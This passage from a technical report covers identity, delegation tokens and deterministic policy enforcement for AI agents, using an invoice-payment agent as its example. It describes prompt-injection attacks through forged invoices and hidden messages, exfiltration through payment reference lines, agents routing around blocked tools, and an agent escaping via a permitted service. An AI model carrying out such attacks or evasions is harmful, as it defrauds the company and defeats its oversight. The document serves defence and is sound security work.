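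A dedicated identity solves these problems only if the company keeps the agent's rights narrow. A thief who steals a dedicated credential with access to the whole finance system can do as much damage as one who steals a shared key. The theft may also take longer to notice, because the log will record the thief's actions as those of a trusted agent.

### Whose authority does the agent use?

An agent with its own identity can still act by delegation, using authority lent by a named person or another agent. Delegation suits an agent that works for a user who is present. If a clerk asks the agent to pay one invoice, it needs no more than her rights, and only until the payment is made.

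Delegation fits poorly when an agent starts work by itself, for example when an invoice arrives at three in the morning. No employee is there to delegate authority, so the company would have to give the agent ongoing use of some employee's authority. The log would then attribute the agent's actions to that employee, even if they were asleep at the time. When the employee left the company, the agent would either stop working or continue under that person's name. An agent that starts work by itself therefore needs its own access rights, which the company grants and for which a named person is accountable.

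These arrangements don't match the three levels exactly. Delegation usually suits a supervised agent, since a person is involved in every payment. The semi-autonomous invoice agent could act for the approving clerk on the 40 large payments and under its own authority on the 360 small ones.

Attributing payments is harder when a clerk launches a fully autonomous agent each morning and sees none of the 400 payments it makes. She chose to start the agent, but a log that records every payment as made on her behalf would overstate what she decided. It would be more accurate to let the agent pay on its own authority and record separately who started it.

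### Registering the agent and issuing keys

An agent's identity begins with an entry in a register of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the register, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. The comparison can reveal an agent that somebody set up without telling anyone, or an account that still works months after its agent stopped.

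The entry should name a person responsible for the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, also wants an owner on record for every such identity. For the invoice agent, the owner could be the finance manager, who has the authority to stop it, but not the contractor who installed it. The company also needs to name a deputy and set a reminder to replace either person when they change jobs.

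It is less clear what else the entry should contain. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which facts are essential to an agent's identity and whether they should be fixed or change with each task. The invoice company might record the agent's purpose, AI model, tools, rights and next review date, because a change to any of these could be a reason to review its access.

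The company then issues the agent a pair of keys. The program around the model signs requests with the private key, and the payment system checks the signatures with the matching public key, so the private key never has to leave the agent's machine. Only the program around the model should be able to read the private key, because a forged invoice could cause the model to reveal a key that appears in its instructions.

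Some outside services accept only a fixed password or key. The company can store that credential in a vault, a program that gives the agent only a reference to it. When the agent needs the service, the vault makes the call or returns a token for that one call. Otsuka and colleagues note that a thief who copies the reference gets nothing usable. But an attacker who controls the agent while it runs could still use the vault to make calls.

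### Proving which program is running

The identity system has to verify that a program requesting a credential is the invoice agent before issuing it. Workload identity makes this possible by tying the identity of a running program, or workload, to facts that other software can check. A password wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would then have to protect the password.

The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIRE is software that implements it. For the invoice agent, the process would work like this:

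1. An administrator registers a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`, and the properties that a program must have to use it. They might include the operating-system account it runs under and a digital fingerprint of its software package.
2. When the agent's program starts, it asks a SPIRE helper on the same machine for a credential.
3. SPIRE checks the properties itself instead of accepting the program's description of them.
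4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the registered name.
5. The agent and the payment system show each other their certificates and open an encrypted connection, a method known as mutual TLS.

A rogue program on the same machine can't obtain the invoice agent's credential just by requesting it, because the program runs under a different account or has a different fingerprint. The agent and the payment system also don't need a shared password.

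The check covers the program but not the behaviour of the model inside it. An agent with a valid certificate can still follow a prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a gap in every current method of authentication. The company can narrow the gap slightly by keeping the agent's instructions inside the software package. Any change to them then alters the fingerprint, and the agent gets no new credential until an administrator registers the new version. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can update the model without changing the fingerprint.

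Mutual TLS also identifies only the two ends of one connection. If the invoice agent reaches the payment system through a gateway, the payment system receives the gateway's certificate, not the agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services, which is sound but not enough here. AIMS, a draft standard, adds a token that travels with the request through the gateway. The agent uses its private key to sign each request, including the request's address, the time and a single-use number, so a copied token is useless without that key.

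### Tokens that last for one task

Once its identity is established, the agent can ask the company's authorisation server for an access token. A thief who stole the token could make one payment a second if the payment system accepted payments at that rate and no other limit applied.

| What the token permits (invented figures) | Most the thief could send |
|---|---|
| Any payment under €5,000, for eight hours | Almost €144 million |
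| Any payment under €5,000, for five minutes | Almost €1.5 million |
| One payment of €900 to the furniture supplier's account on file | €900, to the supplier |

Cutting the token's life from eight hours to five minutes reduces the possible loss by a factor of 96, but the remaining possible loss is still nearly two days' worth of the company's normal payments. The token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. A limit of 450,000 euros a day on unapproved payments would cap the loss from either broad token, and the token for a single payment is almost useless to a thief. The payment system must also refuse to accept that single-payment token twice.

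Most online services use OAuth, a family of standards for granting programs limited access. Ordinary OAuth tokens describe rights in broad terms, such as "submit payments". NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that lets a token specify details such as the account and the amount. NIST also recommends tokens that work only for the program that received them, for example through DPoP, which requires the program to prove with each use that it holds the right key.

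*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that a long task may outlast its first short-lived token and that the way the agent renews the token must not undermine least privilege. If the invoice agent could renew a payment token indefinitely, so could a thief who took over the agent. The company could instead have the authorisation server check the invoice's current status before issuing another token.

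The receiving system should also recheck the agent's rights on each request. In one of the Five Eyes agencies' fictional scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool can use those old permissions to reach account-management functions.

### Reviewing access and retiring the agent

Agents tend to accumulate access rights, because people notice a missing right as soon as it blocks a task but rarely notice an unnecessary one. A reviewer can compare the rights the invoice agent has with those it used in the past three months. If it once needed access to supplier contracts for a data clean-up and hasn't opened them since, the company can remove that access. The agent needs some rights only at year end, so the responsible person should check the list of unused rights before anyone removes them.

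When the company retires the agent, an administrator first removes its registration so that no system issues it new credentials. If the administrator only cancelled its current token, the agent could request another. The administrator then cancels any credentials that are still valid and deletes the agent from the access lists of the payment system, the bank and every other connected service. SCIM, a standard companies use to create and remove staff accounts across many systems, could automate much of this. Booth and colleagues are considering it for agents.

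The company should keep the old logs and never give the retired agent's name to a new one. Otherwise an auditor looking into a payment from last year might question the owner of the wrong agent.

### A token that names both the clerk and the agent

Delegation creates a record-keeping problem because each payment involves two parties, the clerk and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to swap one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token represents only the clerk, so the payment system can't tell that an agent is using it, while a delegation token identifies both.

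When a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay an invoice, the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the clerk's token. The server checks both and returns a new token. Its contents might look like this (an invented example):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:submit",
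  "iat": 1791190800,
  "exp": 1791191100
}
```

The `sub` field (subject) names the clerk whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) names the agent. The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the only system that should accept it. The `scope` field states what the token permits. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token is valid for five minutes. The server signs the whole token, so any later change invalidates the signature.

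The server should grant only rights that the clerk and the agent both have. If the clerk may pay up to 20,000 euros and the agent up to 5,000, the agent may pay up to 5,000 on her behalf. If a trainee with a 500-euro limit uses the same agent, the limit is 500 euros.

If the agent started work by itself, `sub` would name the invoice agent and the token would have no `act` field. The payment log would then correctly show that no clerk was involved, and an auditor could use the register to find the finance manager. Neither token proves that anyone wanted a particular payment. The one that names the clerk shows only that the server accepted her token and the agent's credential together.

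### Sub-agents

Suppose the invoice agent passes scanned invoices to a sub-agent, another agent that reads them and returns the text. The sub-agent needs permission to open the scans but not to send payments. Its rights must be no wider than the invoice agent's, or the invoice agent could get around its own limits by creating a more powerful sub-agent.

The rule applies to amounts and expiry times as well as to types of action. If the invoice agent may pay 450,000 euros a day and creates three sub-agents with the same limit, none of them has wider rights than the parent, but together they could pay 1.35 million a day. The payment system must therefore count their payments together against the parent's limit.

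Token exchange can record the sub-agent by placing one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scan-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "invoices:read"
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent now acting, and the inner one names the agent that delegated the work to it. Within one company, a single authorisation server can compare the requested scope with the parent's and refuse anything wider. The Five Eyes agencies also want organisations to let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records who granted what to whom.

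This is much harder across several companies. Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons. No widely used token format carries a chain of delegation that every service can verify, and services don't share a vocabulary for comparing rights. If one company calls a right "submit payments" and another calls it "treasury write", software can't tell which is wider.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking them over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six versions of the actor-chain record, some of which hide part of the chain from the services that receive the token. A company may not want a supplier to see the names of all its internal agents, but without those names the supplier can't investigate what went wrong.

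*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, requires a token to name whoever delegated most recently but makes the full delegation chain optional. In the scanning example, a token that met only the minimum would name the invoice agent as the source of authority and might omit the clerk. An auditor should therefore check whether a product stores the full chain, even if the product follows the proposal.

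### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The term fits an agent particularly well because an agent accepts requests in ordinary language and often can't tell who is allowed to make them.

The Five Eyes guidance describes a procurement agent that becomes a confused deputy when an attacker takes over one of its minor tools. The attacker has no permission to change contracts or approve payments, but the agent does, and it acts on the attacker's carefully worded requests. No alarm goes off, and the audit logs look normal because every action comes from the agent's genuine account.

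The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows that a dedicated identity alone wouldn't prevent one. The financial system correctly identifies the agent and confirms that it may approve payments, but receives no information about who asked for them.

Delegation can supply that information when a user makes the request. If the trainee with the 500-euro limit asks the invoice agent to pay 4,000 euros, the agent could make the payment on its own authority. If the agent used a delegated token instead, the server would reject the payment because it exceeds the trainee's limit. This works only if the agent cannot switch to its own authority when the delegated request fails.

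Delegation is much less useful against a forged invoice, because the fraudster has no account at the company whose rights the server could check. When an agent starts work itself, its token doesn't identify a user either. The company then has to rely on giving the agent narrow rights and checking each payment outside the model.

The way an agent connects to its tools can also make the problem worse. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Otsuka and colleagues report that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can generally use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one. If the invoice agent's server has tools for searching supplier records and for changing bank details, a prompt injection could make the agent change bank details even if its task only requires searching records. The company could put the bank-details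 tool on a separate server that the invoice agent's identity can't access.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

In late 2026, companies could already use OAuth, RFC 8693 and SPIFFE, but no finished standard covered the full lifecycle of an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, proposals, regulations and guidance documents and rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with related work called WIMSE, as ready for production. That entry covers how to identify programs, but not what they are allowed to do.

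NIST's concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents inside organisations. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, and the project is intended to produce a practice guide based on laboratory work with commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had released a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI", so readers may need to search for both terms.

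At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, most of the work on agents consisted of drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless renewed. These drafts include the proposal by Prasad and colleagues and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which would make different kinds of token represent the person and the agent in the same way. The AIMS draft combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth into one design for agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

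The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published South's paper in October 2025. The paper separates what companies can do with existing methods from problems that still need work, such as delegation from one agent to another. The OpenID Foundation (2026) described it as a call to action in its March reply to a NIST request for information. Because the paper is not a specification, a supplier can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. A buyer would learn more by checking whether a product gives each agent its own account, issues short-lived tokens and records both parties to a delegation.

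### Does an agent need a new kind of identity?

South argues that an agent using outside services is essentially a client application, like a web or phone app, and that years of experience with OAuth are a sound starting point. NIST similarly sees most of the problems as old ones, such as shared passwords and excessive rights, that agents make worse. On this view, companies mainly need to apply methods they already have. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that identity for agents needs a design from first principles, because agents have no body, no lasting memory by default and no legal standing, anyone with the files can copy them, and the same input can produce different actions.

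Most of these differences are good reasons not to give an agent a person's login, but weaker reasons not to give it a service account. Ordinary programs also have no body or legal standing, and companies run thousands of short-lived copies of them, which SPIFFE was made to handle. Otsuka and colleagues themselves report that the payments company Block has used SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. An agent's unpredictable behaviour doesn't rule out an ordinary account either, because an account doesn't guarantee what its holder will do.

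The case for a new kind of identity is stronger where an agent's behaviour can change while its account stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity, so that changing the model would require a new identity. That could work for a company that runs its own model, but a company that rents one usually can't inspect it. Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll script, because nobody can fully predict which rights the agent will need. Booth and colleagues list this as an open question.

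The disagreement is partly about what identity means. Otsuka and colleagues define it as the continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. By that definition, no account or certificate could be enough. If identity only has to establish which program is acting, on whose authority and with what rights, existing methods can establish most of this inside one company, and monitoring can cover the agent's behaviour. The invoice company therefore has no reason to wait for a new standard before giving its agent a separate account, a responsible owner and short-lived tokens.

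The company would have a better reason to be cautious if a supplier's agent began negotiating payment dates with the company's own agent. The company's SPIRE software can't inspect a program on the supplier's machines, and the two companies may describe rights differently. NIST's first project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. Until both companies can verify each other's agents and the authority behind them, the invoice agent should treat a message from the supplier's agent like an emailed invoice and check its claims before paying.

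## Enforcing limits outside the model

A forged invoice can make the invoice agent misuse its own account even when the payment system identifies the agent correctly, so the company also has to limit what the agent can do with that account. For example, if the company wants the agent to pay only the bank accounts in its supplier file, it could say so in the agent's instructions, have a second AI model check each payment, or have ordinary software refuse payments to any other bank account.

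### An instruction, a filter and a rule

An instruction is a sentence in the prompt, the text the model works from. The model reads it alongside the invoices, and nothing forces it to comply. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well an agent follows instructions when nobody is attacking. The agent had an airline's written policy and handled simulated customer requests. Of its calls that changed something, 66.3 per cent broke a clause the researchers could check. The share is 36.8 per cent if one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes. When ordinary software enforced the policy, the share on the stricter reading fell to 2.6 per cent. The researchers were testing their own company's system. Their agent also ran on a fairly small model, so a leading model would probably obey more often.

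A second AI model can act as a filter, but it has to judge material that an attacker may have written. Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, where the data the agent reads contains hidden instructions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 test tasks, using a model from 2024. Attacks still succeeded 25.4 per cent of the time when the prompt repeated the user's request as a reminder. With a classifier that looks for hidden instructions, 7.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.1 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1 per cent without a defence.

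Those attacks were fixed in advance. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) cites research in which attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences tested, including filters based on language models.

A rule in ordinary software compares the account number in the payment with the one in the supplier file. It doesn't use the wording of the invoice, so an attacker can't change the result by changing that wording. *Only What You've Signed up For* points out that even an attacker who knows a sound policy can at most steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

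A rule also takes little time to run. Yu, Kim and Choi compared their software with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change. The agent completed about as many tasks with either check, but the simulations took 74 per cent longer with the model. The software needed about three millionths of a second per decision.

### What "deterministic" promises

Deterministic enforcement means that the software always makes the same decision for the same request and state. The state is everything the software looks up, such as the supplier file, the open orders and the day's payments. The software may allow a payment of 2,500 euros at ten o'clock and refuse an identical one at three because the supplier has reached its daily limit. This is still deterministic, since the state changed between the two requests.

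Language models are less consistent than rules. Even with its randomness setting at zero, the model Yu, Kim and Choi used could give different answers to the same input, so they ran it five times and took a majority vote. Consistency matters because an attacker can send the same forged invoice 15 times and hope that a model-based filter misses it once. A rule that blocks the first attempt will block the rest unless the state has changed. But if the rule has a gap, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

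Deterministic enforcement doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In one test, a telecom company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. A language model turned this into a rule that refused payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time staff should send them. When the researchers replayed earlier sessions in which the agent had completed its task, the rule wrongly refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

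### Following one tool call

The machinery has two parts. An enforcement point intercepts each tool call, and a decision point applies the policy to it. XACML, an older standard for access rules, already separates these roles. If the invoice agent wants to pay 900 euros to the furniture supplier, the following happens:

1. The agent writes a call to the payment tool, with the supplier, account number, amount and order number.
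2. The enforcement point receives the call. Only the enforcement point can reach the payment system, so the agent can't go around it.
3. It verifies the agent's identity from its access token and passes the identity and the details of the call to the decision point.
4. The decision point looks up the supplier, the order and the day's payments in the company's records and applies the policy.
5. It returns "allow" or "refuse", with a reason.
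6. After "allow", the enforcement point sends exactly the call that the decision point checked. After "refuse", it sends nothing to the payment system and returns an error to the agent.

An approval gate can use the same machinery with a third answer, "hold". A fully autonomous agent gets only "allow" or "refuse".

The decision point must take its facts from sources the agent can't alter. NOMOS uses only results from real tools and messages from the user, not the agent's own claims. This protection fails if the agent can edit the supplier file or create purchase orders, because it could then produce the facts the policy requires.

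If two payments of 3,000 euros arrive at the same moment, and the decision point checks both before recording either, both could pass a limit on total spending that has room for only one. To prevent this, the software should reserve the amount as part of the decision and release it if the payment fails.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes three options after a refusal: stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning a message to the agent. By default, the software gives the agent the reason for the refusal and suggests trying other tools or details. This helps when the agent has mistyped an order number. It can also encourage the agent to look for a way around a limit, so every route to a payment needs an enforcement point.

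*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) notes that an enforcement point can run in several places, including the agent's software, a separate gateway or the system that carries out the action. Wherever it runs, it needs to control the final step. One version of Progent runs as a gateway outside the agent, so it can't control built-in tools that bypass it. The invoice company should therefore put its check immediately before the payment system or inside it.

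### Refusal by default

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, including calls to tools added after the policy was written. If a call matches both an allowing rule and a forbidding rule, the forbidding rule takes precedence.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. The rule "refuse payments to suppliers under investigation" lets a payment through if the investigation record has disappeared, while "allow payments only to suppliers whose record shows no investigation" blocks it. For confirmations and authorisations, Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer rules that require a condition to be met.

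Rules that block attacks can also stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, one rule depended on a detail that the tool didn't supply, so it never blocked anything. Replacing it with a broader rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

### The danger of a remembered "allow"

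To save time, a system might check an agent's permissions once and reuse the result. In the support-ticket scenario mentioned earlier, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, an attacker who takes over a scheduling tool can use permissions that the system checked only at start-up. The fictional organisation had added that tool from another company without a thorough review. It had also failed to separate its agents properly, so the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments.

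The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. This would help only if the policy also considered what the ticket required. If the policy let the support agent change any account at any time, checking each call would still allow every change. Separating the agents would have limited the damage even if the check had failed.

A decision can also become outdated between the check and the action. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order passes the check and waits in a queue, but conditions change and the agent's trading limit shrinks before the order goes out. His design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, and the last enforcement point rejects an order checked under an old version. He has tested it only with a simulated broker.

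The invoice company has the same problem if its bank collects a payment file each evening. Suppose the decision point allows a payment at two o'clock, and at three the finance department blocks the supplier because someone has broken into the supplier's email. The company needs to check the payment again when the file goes out.

### If the policy service fails

If the enforcement point gets no answer because the decision point has crashed or the network is down, it can either "fail open" (let calls through) or "fail closed" (refuse them). Failing open would give an attacker a reason to disable the decision point, since that would remove every limit at once.

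For payments, failing closed is usually the better choice. At the normal pace, each hour of failure delays 50 invoices worth 100,000 euros, but most suppliers can wait an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends fail-safe settings and systems that keep some functions running when others fail. For instance, the invoice agent could keep reading invoices and preparing drafts while a clerk makes urgent payments by hand. Without a manual option, staff under month-end pressure might switch off the check.

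The decision point should also refuse a payment when it can't read the supplier file or the day's totals. If it used an old copy of the file instead, it might approve a payment to a fraudster's account that the company removed that morning. If the payment system stops responding, the enforcement point may get no confirmation of whether a payment went through. Each payment therefore needs a unique number, so that retrying it can't pay the supplier twice.

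### A policy for the invoice agent

Here is a short policy for the fully autonomous invoice agent. The limits are invented, and the company would choose its own using the considerations described earlier for approval thresholds.

```text
Refuse every call that no rule below allows.

ALLOW reading invoices, purchase orders and supplier records.

ALLOW a payment only if all of these are true:
  1. The supplier is in the supplier file.
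  2. The account number matches the one in the file.
  3. An open order to this supplier has at least this amount left to pay.
  4. The payment is above €0 and below €5,000.
  5. Today's payments to this supplier, including this one, total no more than €6,000.

FORBID any change to a supplier's bank details.
```

The policy already refuses everything it does not allow, but the last line protects the company if somebody later adds a rule such as "allow updates to supplier records", because the line forbidding those updates overrides the new rule. A clerk can pay the large invoices that the policy refuses.

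Three requests show what the policy does. None of the suppliers has received a payment earlier that day.

| Invented request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €900 to the furniture supplier's account on file, for an open order of €900 | Allowed, correctly | All five conditions are true |
| €4,200 to the furniture supplier at a new account number, taken from a forged email | Refused, correctly | The account does not match the file |
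| €3,800 to a printing firm's account on file, for an open order of €3,800; the brochures never arrived | Allowed, wrongly | No condition covers delivery |

After the forged email, the agent might try to change the supplier's bank details so that the account matches, but the policy forbids this too. The payment to the printing firm is harmful but meets every condition. The company could add a sixth condition requiring a delivery record, but the policy would still allow payment for brochures that arrived with the wrong text.

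Yu, Kim and Choi measured a similar gap on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent still sent money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permitted. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the simulated payments totalled $41,250. Most of that was four instalments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. The researchers suggest requiring a specific request for each payment, but have not tested this.

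Policies also block legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a policy that allowed payments only to a list of known payees, using two recent models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attacks failed even without the list, because the models resisted them. With the list, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent, because the policy blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test used only 20 task-and-attack pairs per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but any company that uses such a list will face the same problem when it first pays a new supplier.

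Before using its policy, the invoice company can run last month's 8,000 payments through it and examine the refusals. This will reveal rules that block normal work, but old payments may include few attacks. To test the policy against attacks, staff can write harmful calls by hand and send them straight to the enforcement point. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly inserts the attacker's tool call directly to simulate a completely compromised model, so the result depends mainly on the enforcement and not on the model's ability to resist the attack.

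### Designs that control more than single calls

The sample policy compares the account number with the file but doesn't track where the agent got its other information. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks those sources too. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL translates the user's task into a fixed program and strictly controls how information moves through it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as separating the order of the steps from the data they handle.

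If a clerk asked such an agent to pay the furniture supplier's latest invoice, the program might read the invoice, get the account number from the supplier file and submit the payment. Text in the invoice could supply the amount but couldn't add a step, such as emailing the supplier list to a stranger. A rule could also require that the account number come from the supplier file, which would block payment to a number taken from an email, even if it looked right. The invoice could still contain a false amount, so the company would still need its other conditions.

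In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task, listing the permitted tools and the inputs each may receive. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes letting the agent read messages and post to Slack. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

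The model that updates the policy might also follow the hidden instruction and propose permission to send email. Software therefore compares each new policy with the old one and requires approval if the new one allows anything more. Otherwise, it applies the new policy automatically. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. But a fully autonomous agent has nobody to approve them, so the company would have to refuse all such updates or accept them automatically. Shi and colleagues used automatic acceptance in their main tests, and 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

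NOMOS starts from the organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. A language model converts the policy into rules once, other software checks the rules for certain kinds of mistake, and no model is used in later decisions. Yu, Kim and Choi also ran Progent on the same banking tasks and with the same model as their own system. In the table below, the arrows point from the unprotected agent to the protected one.

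| Design and AgentDojo test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, main published result | Near 0% with CaMeL | 84% → 77% |
| Progent, its developers' test | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking tasks, run by Yu, Kim and Choi | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

Yu, Kim and Choi report the figures for CaMeL and the completion rates from Progent's own test. CaMeL reduced task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model set-ups. The two Progent tests used different models and tasks. The difference in completed tasks between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance, because the comparison used only 16 banking tasks.

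Twelve of the 16 attacks that defeated Progent in the banking test came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy based on that request couldn't restrict the payment to the right account, but the organisation's policy could, because it allowed only payees whom the user had named or paid before. Similarly, a clerk who tells the invoice agent to "pay today's invoices" names no accounts, so the supplier file has to provide them.

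*Only What You've Signed up For* applies the policy even earlier, while the model generates its output, so that the model can't produce a forbidden action. With ideal policies, none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but the agent completed moderately fewer tasks in three of the four task sets. When a language model selected the policy and attackers adapted to the defence, they succeeded in about 10 per cent of the banking scenarios. Enforcement was the same in both cases, so the weakness was in the choice of policy.

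Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes such defences look better than they are, because an agent can plan all but six of its 97 tasks completely in advance and the data contains few instructions that the agent should follow. Their test, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more, and 560 combinations of a task and an attack. It gives the agent 33 tools on average, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn because it depends on its first plan. Progent also became much less capable, because writing an accurate policy is harder with more tools. They conclude that almost none of the ten defences they tested is ready for real use.

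That conclusion is less damaging for an invoice agent than for a general assistant, because reading an invoice, looking up the order and paying the supplier is nearly the same procedure every time. Credit notes and partial deliveries may not fit, but the software can refuse those and leave them to a clerk.

### What rules miss

Ordinary rules can check which data an agent uses but not why. Computer Weekly's opinion article *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* calls one result the "semantic pivot", in which an agent uses permitted access for an unpermitted purpose. In its example, an agent reconciling ledgers finds an error it can't explain, decides that data on wealthy customers might help, and searches their wealth profiles. Every request is technically valid, and the logs record what the agent did but not why. The article says early deployments have shown this problem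 but names none.

In this example, narrower access would have solved much of the problem, because a reconciliation agent has no obvious need for wealth profiles. The pivot is harder to prevent when the same data can serve both a good and a bad purpose. The invoice agent needs suppliers' prices to check their invoices. If it can also send routine queries by email, it could tell the furniture supplier what a competitor charges. Its permissions may allow both reading the price and emailing the supplier.

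Tracking data as CaMeL does could help here, with a rule that data from one supplier's record can't be emailed to another supplier. *Data Flow Control* (2026) argues that limits which don't track data also block safe actions. Without tracking, the company might have to stop the agent from sending any email.

Rules written to enforce a policy can also contain mistakes. Of the airline rules that a language model proposed for NOMOS, 36.7 per cent had structural defects. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate customers first, but the model wrote a rule that blocked the tools that perform authentication. In a separate test without the software that checks for such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. A leading commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake. The checking software finds rules that can't work, but it can't establish that a rule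 matches the policy's meaning.

Task-specific policies have a similar weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on its policies being correct and complete, and that hidden instructions could lead its update mechanism to relax those policies. The invoice company should therefore treat a policy change like a change to the payment system. A second person should review the change, and the agent should be unable to make it.

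Narrow rules are hard to write for a general tool such as a command line, because it has no separate account and amount fields for software to check. Deciding which of its commands need approval is hard for the same reason. If a rule blocks the command that submits payments, the agent could write a small script that does the same thing. Progent has no rules for tools that work through images, such as one that clicks on a screen, where the same click can save a draft or send a payment depending on what the screen displays.

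### Narrower tools and isolation

The simplest response to these problems is to give the agent tools that can do less. The invoice agent's payment tool could accept only an invoice number, and ordinary software could then look up the supplier, account and order. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice, but it couldn't enter a false account number. A narrow tool also makes the policy shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes.

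Some agents do need a command line, for example to convert unusual file formats. Isolation limits the damage by letting the agent reach only what its task requires. The company could run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the network, with copies of the day's invoices and no other company files. A script that deletes everything would then destroy only those copies. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises giving isolated agents no write access to logs, so they can't erase the record of what they did.

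Isolation also requires restricted network access, because an agent with an open connection can still send the invoices to anyone. The company can block all outgoing connections except those to the enforcement point and the model's provider. This is stricter than the UK AI Security Institute's test set-up, which gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The company's agent could get approved tools from a local copy instead.

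Every permitted connection remains a possible way out, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through a service they were allowed to use. One AgentDojo attack tries to use a payment this way, by hiding data in the reference line of a zero-dollar transfer. NOMOS blocked it because the recipient was unknown, but would have allowed the same transfer to a known payee. The invoice company's policy requires an amount above zero, but someone could still hide data in a one-cent payment. Having ordinary software write the reference line from the invoice number would prevent this.

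### Tying access to a declared task

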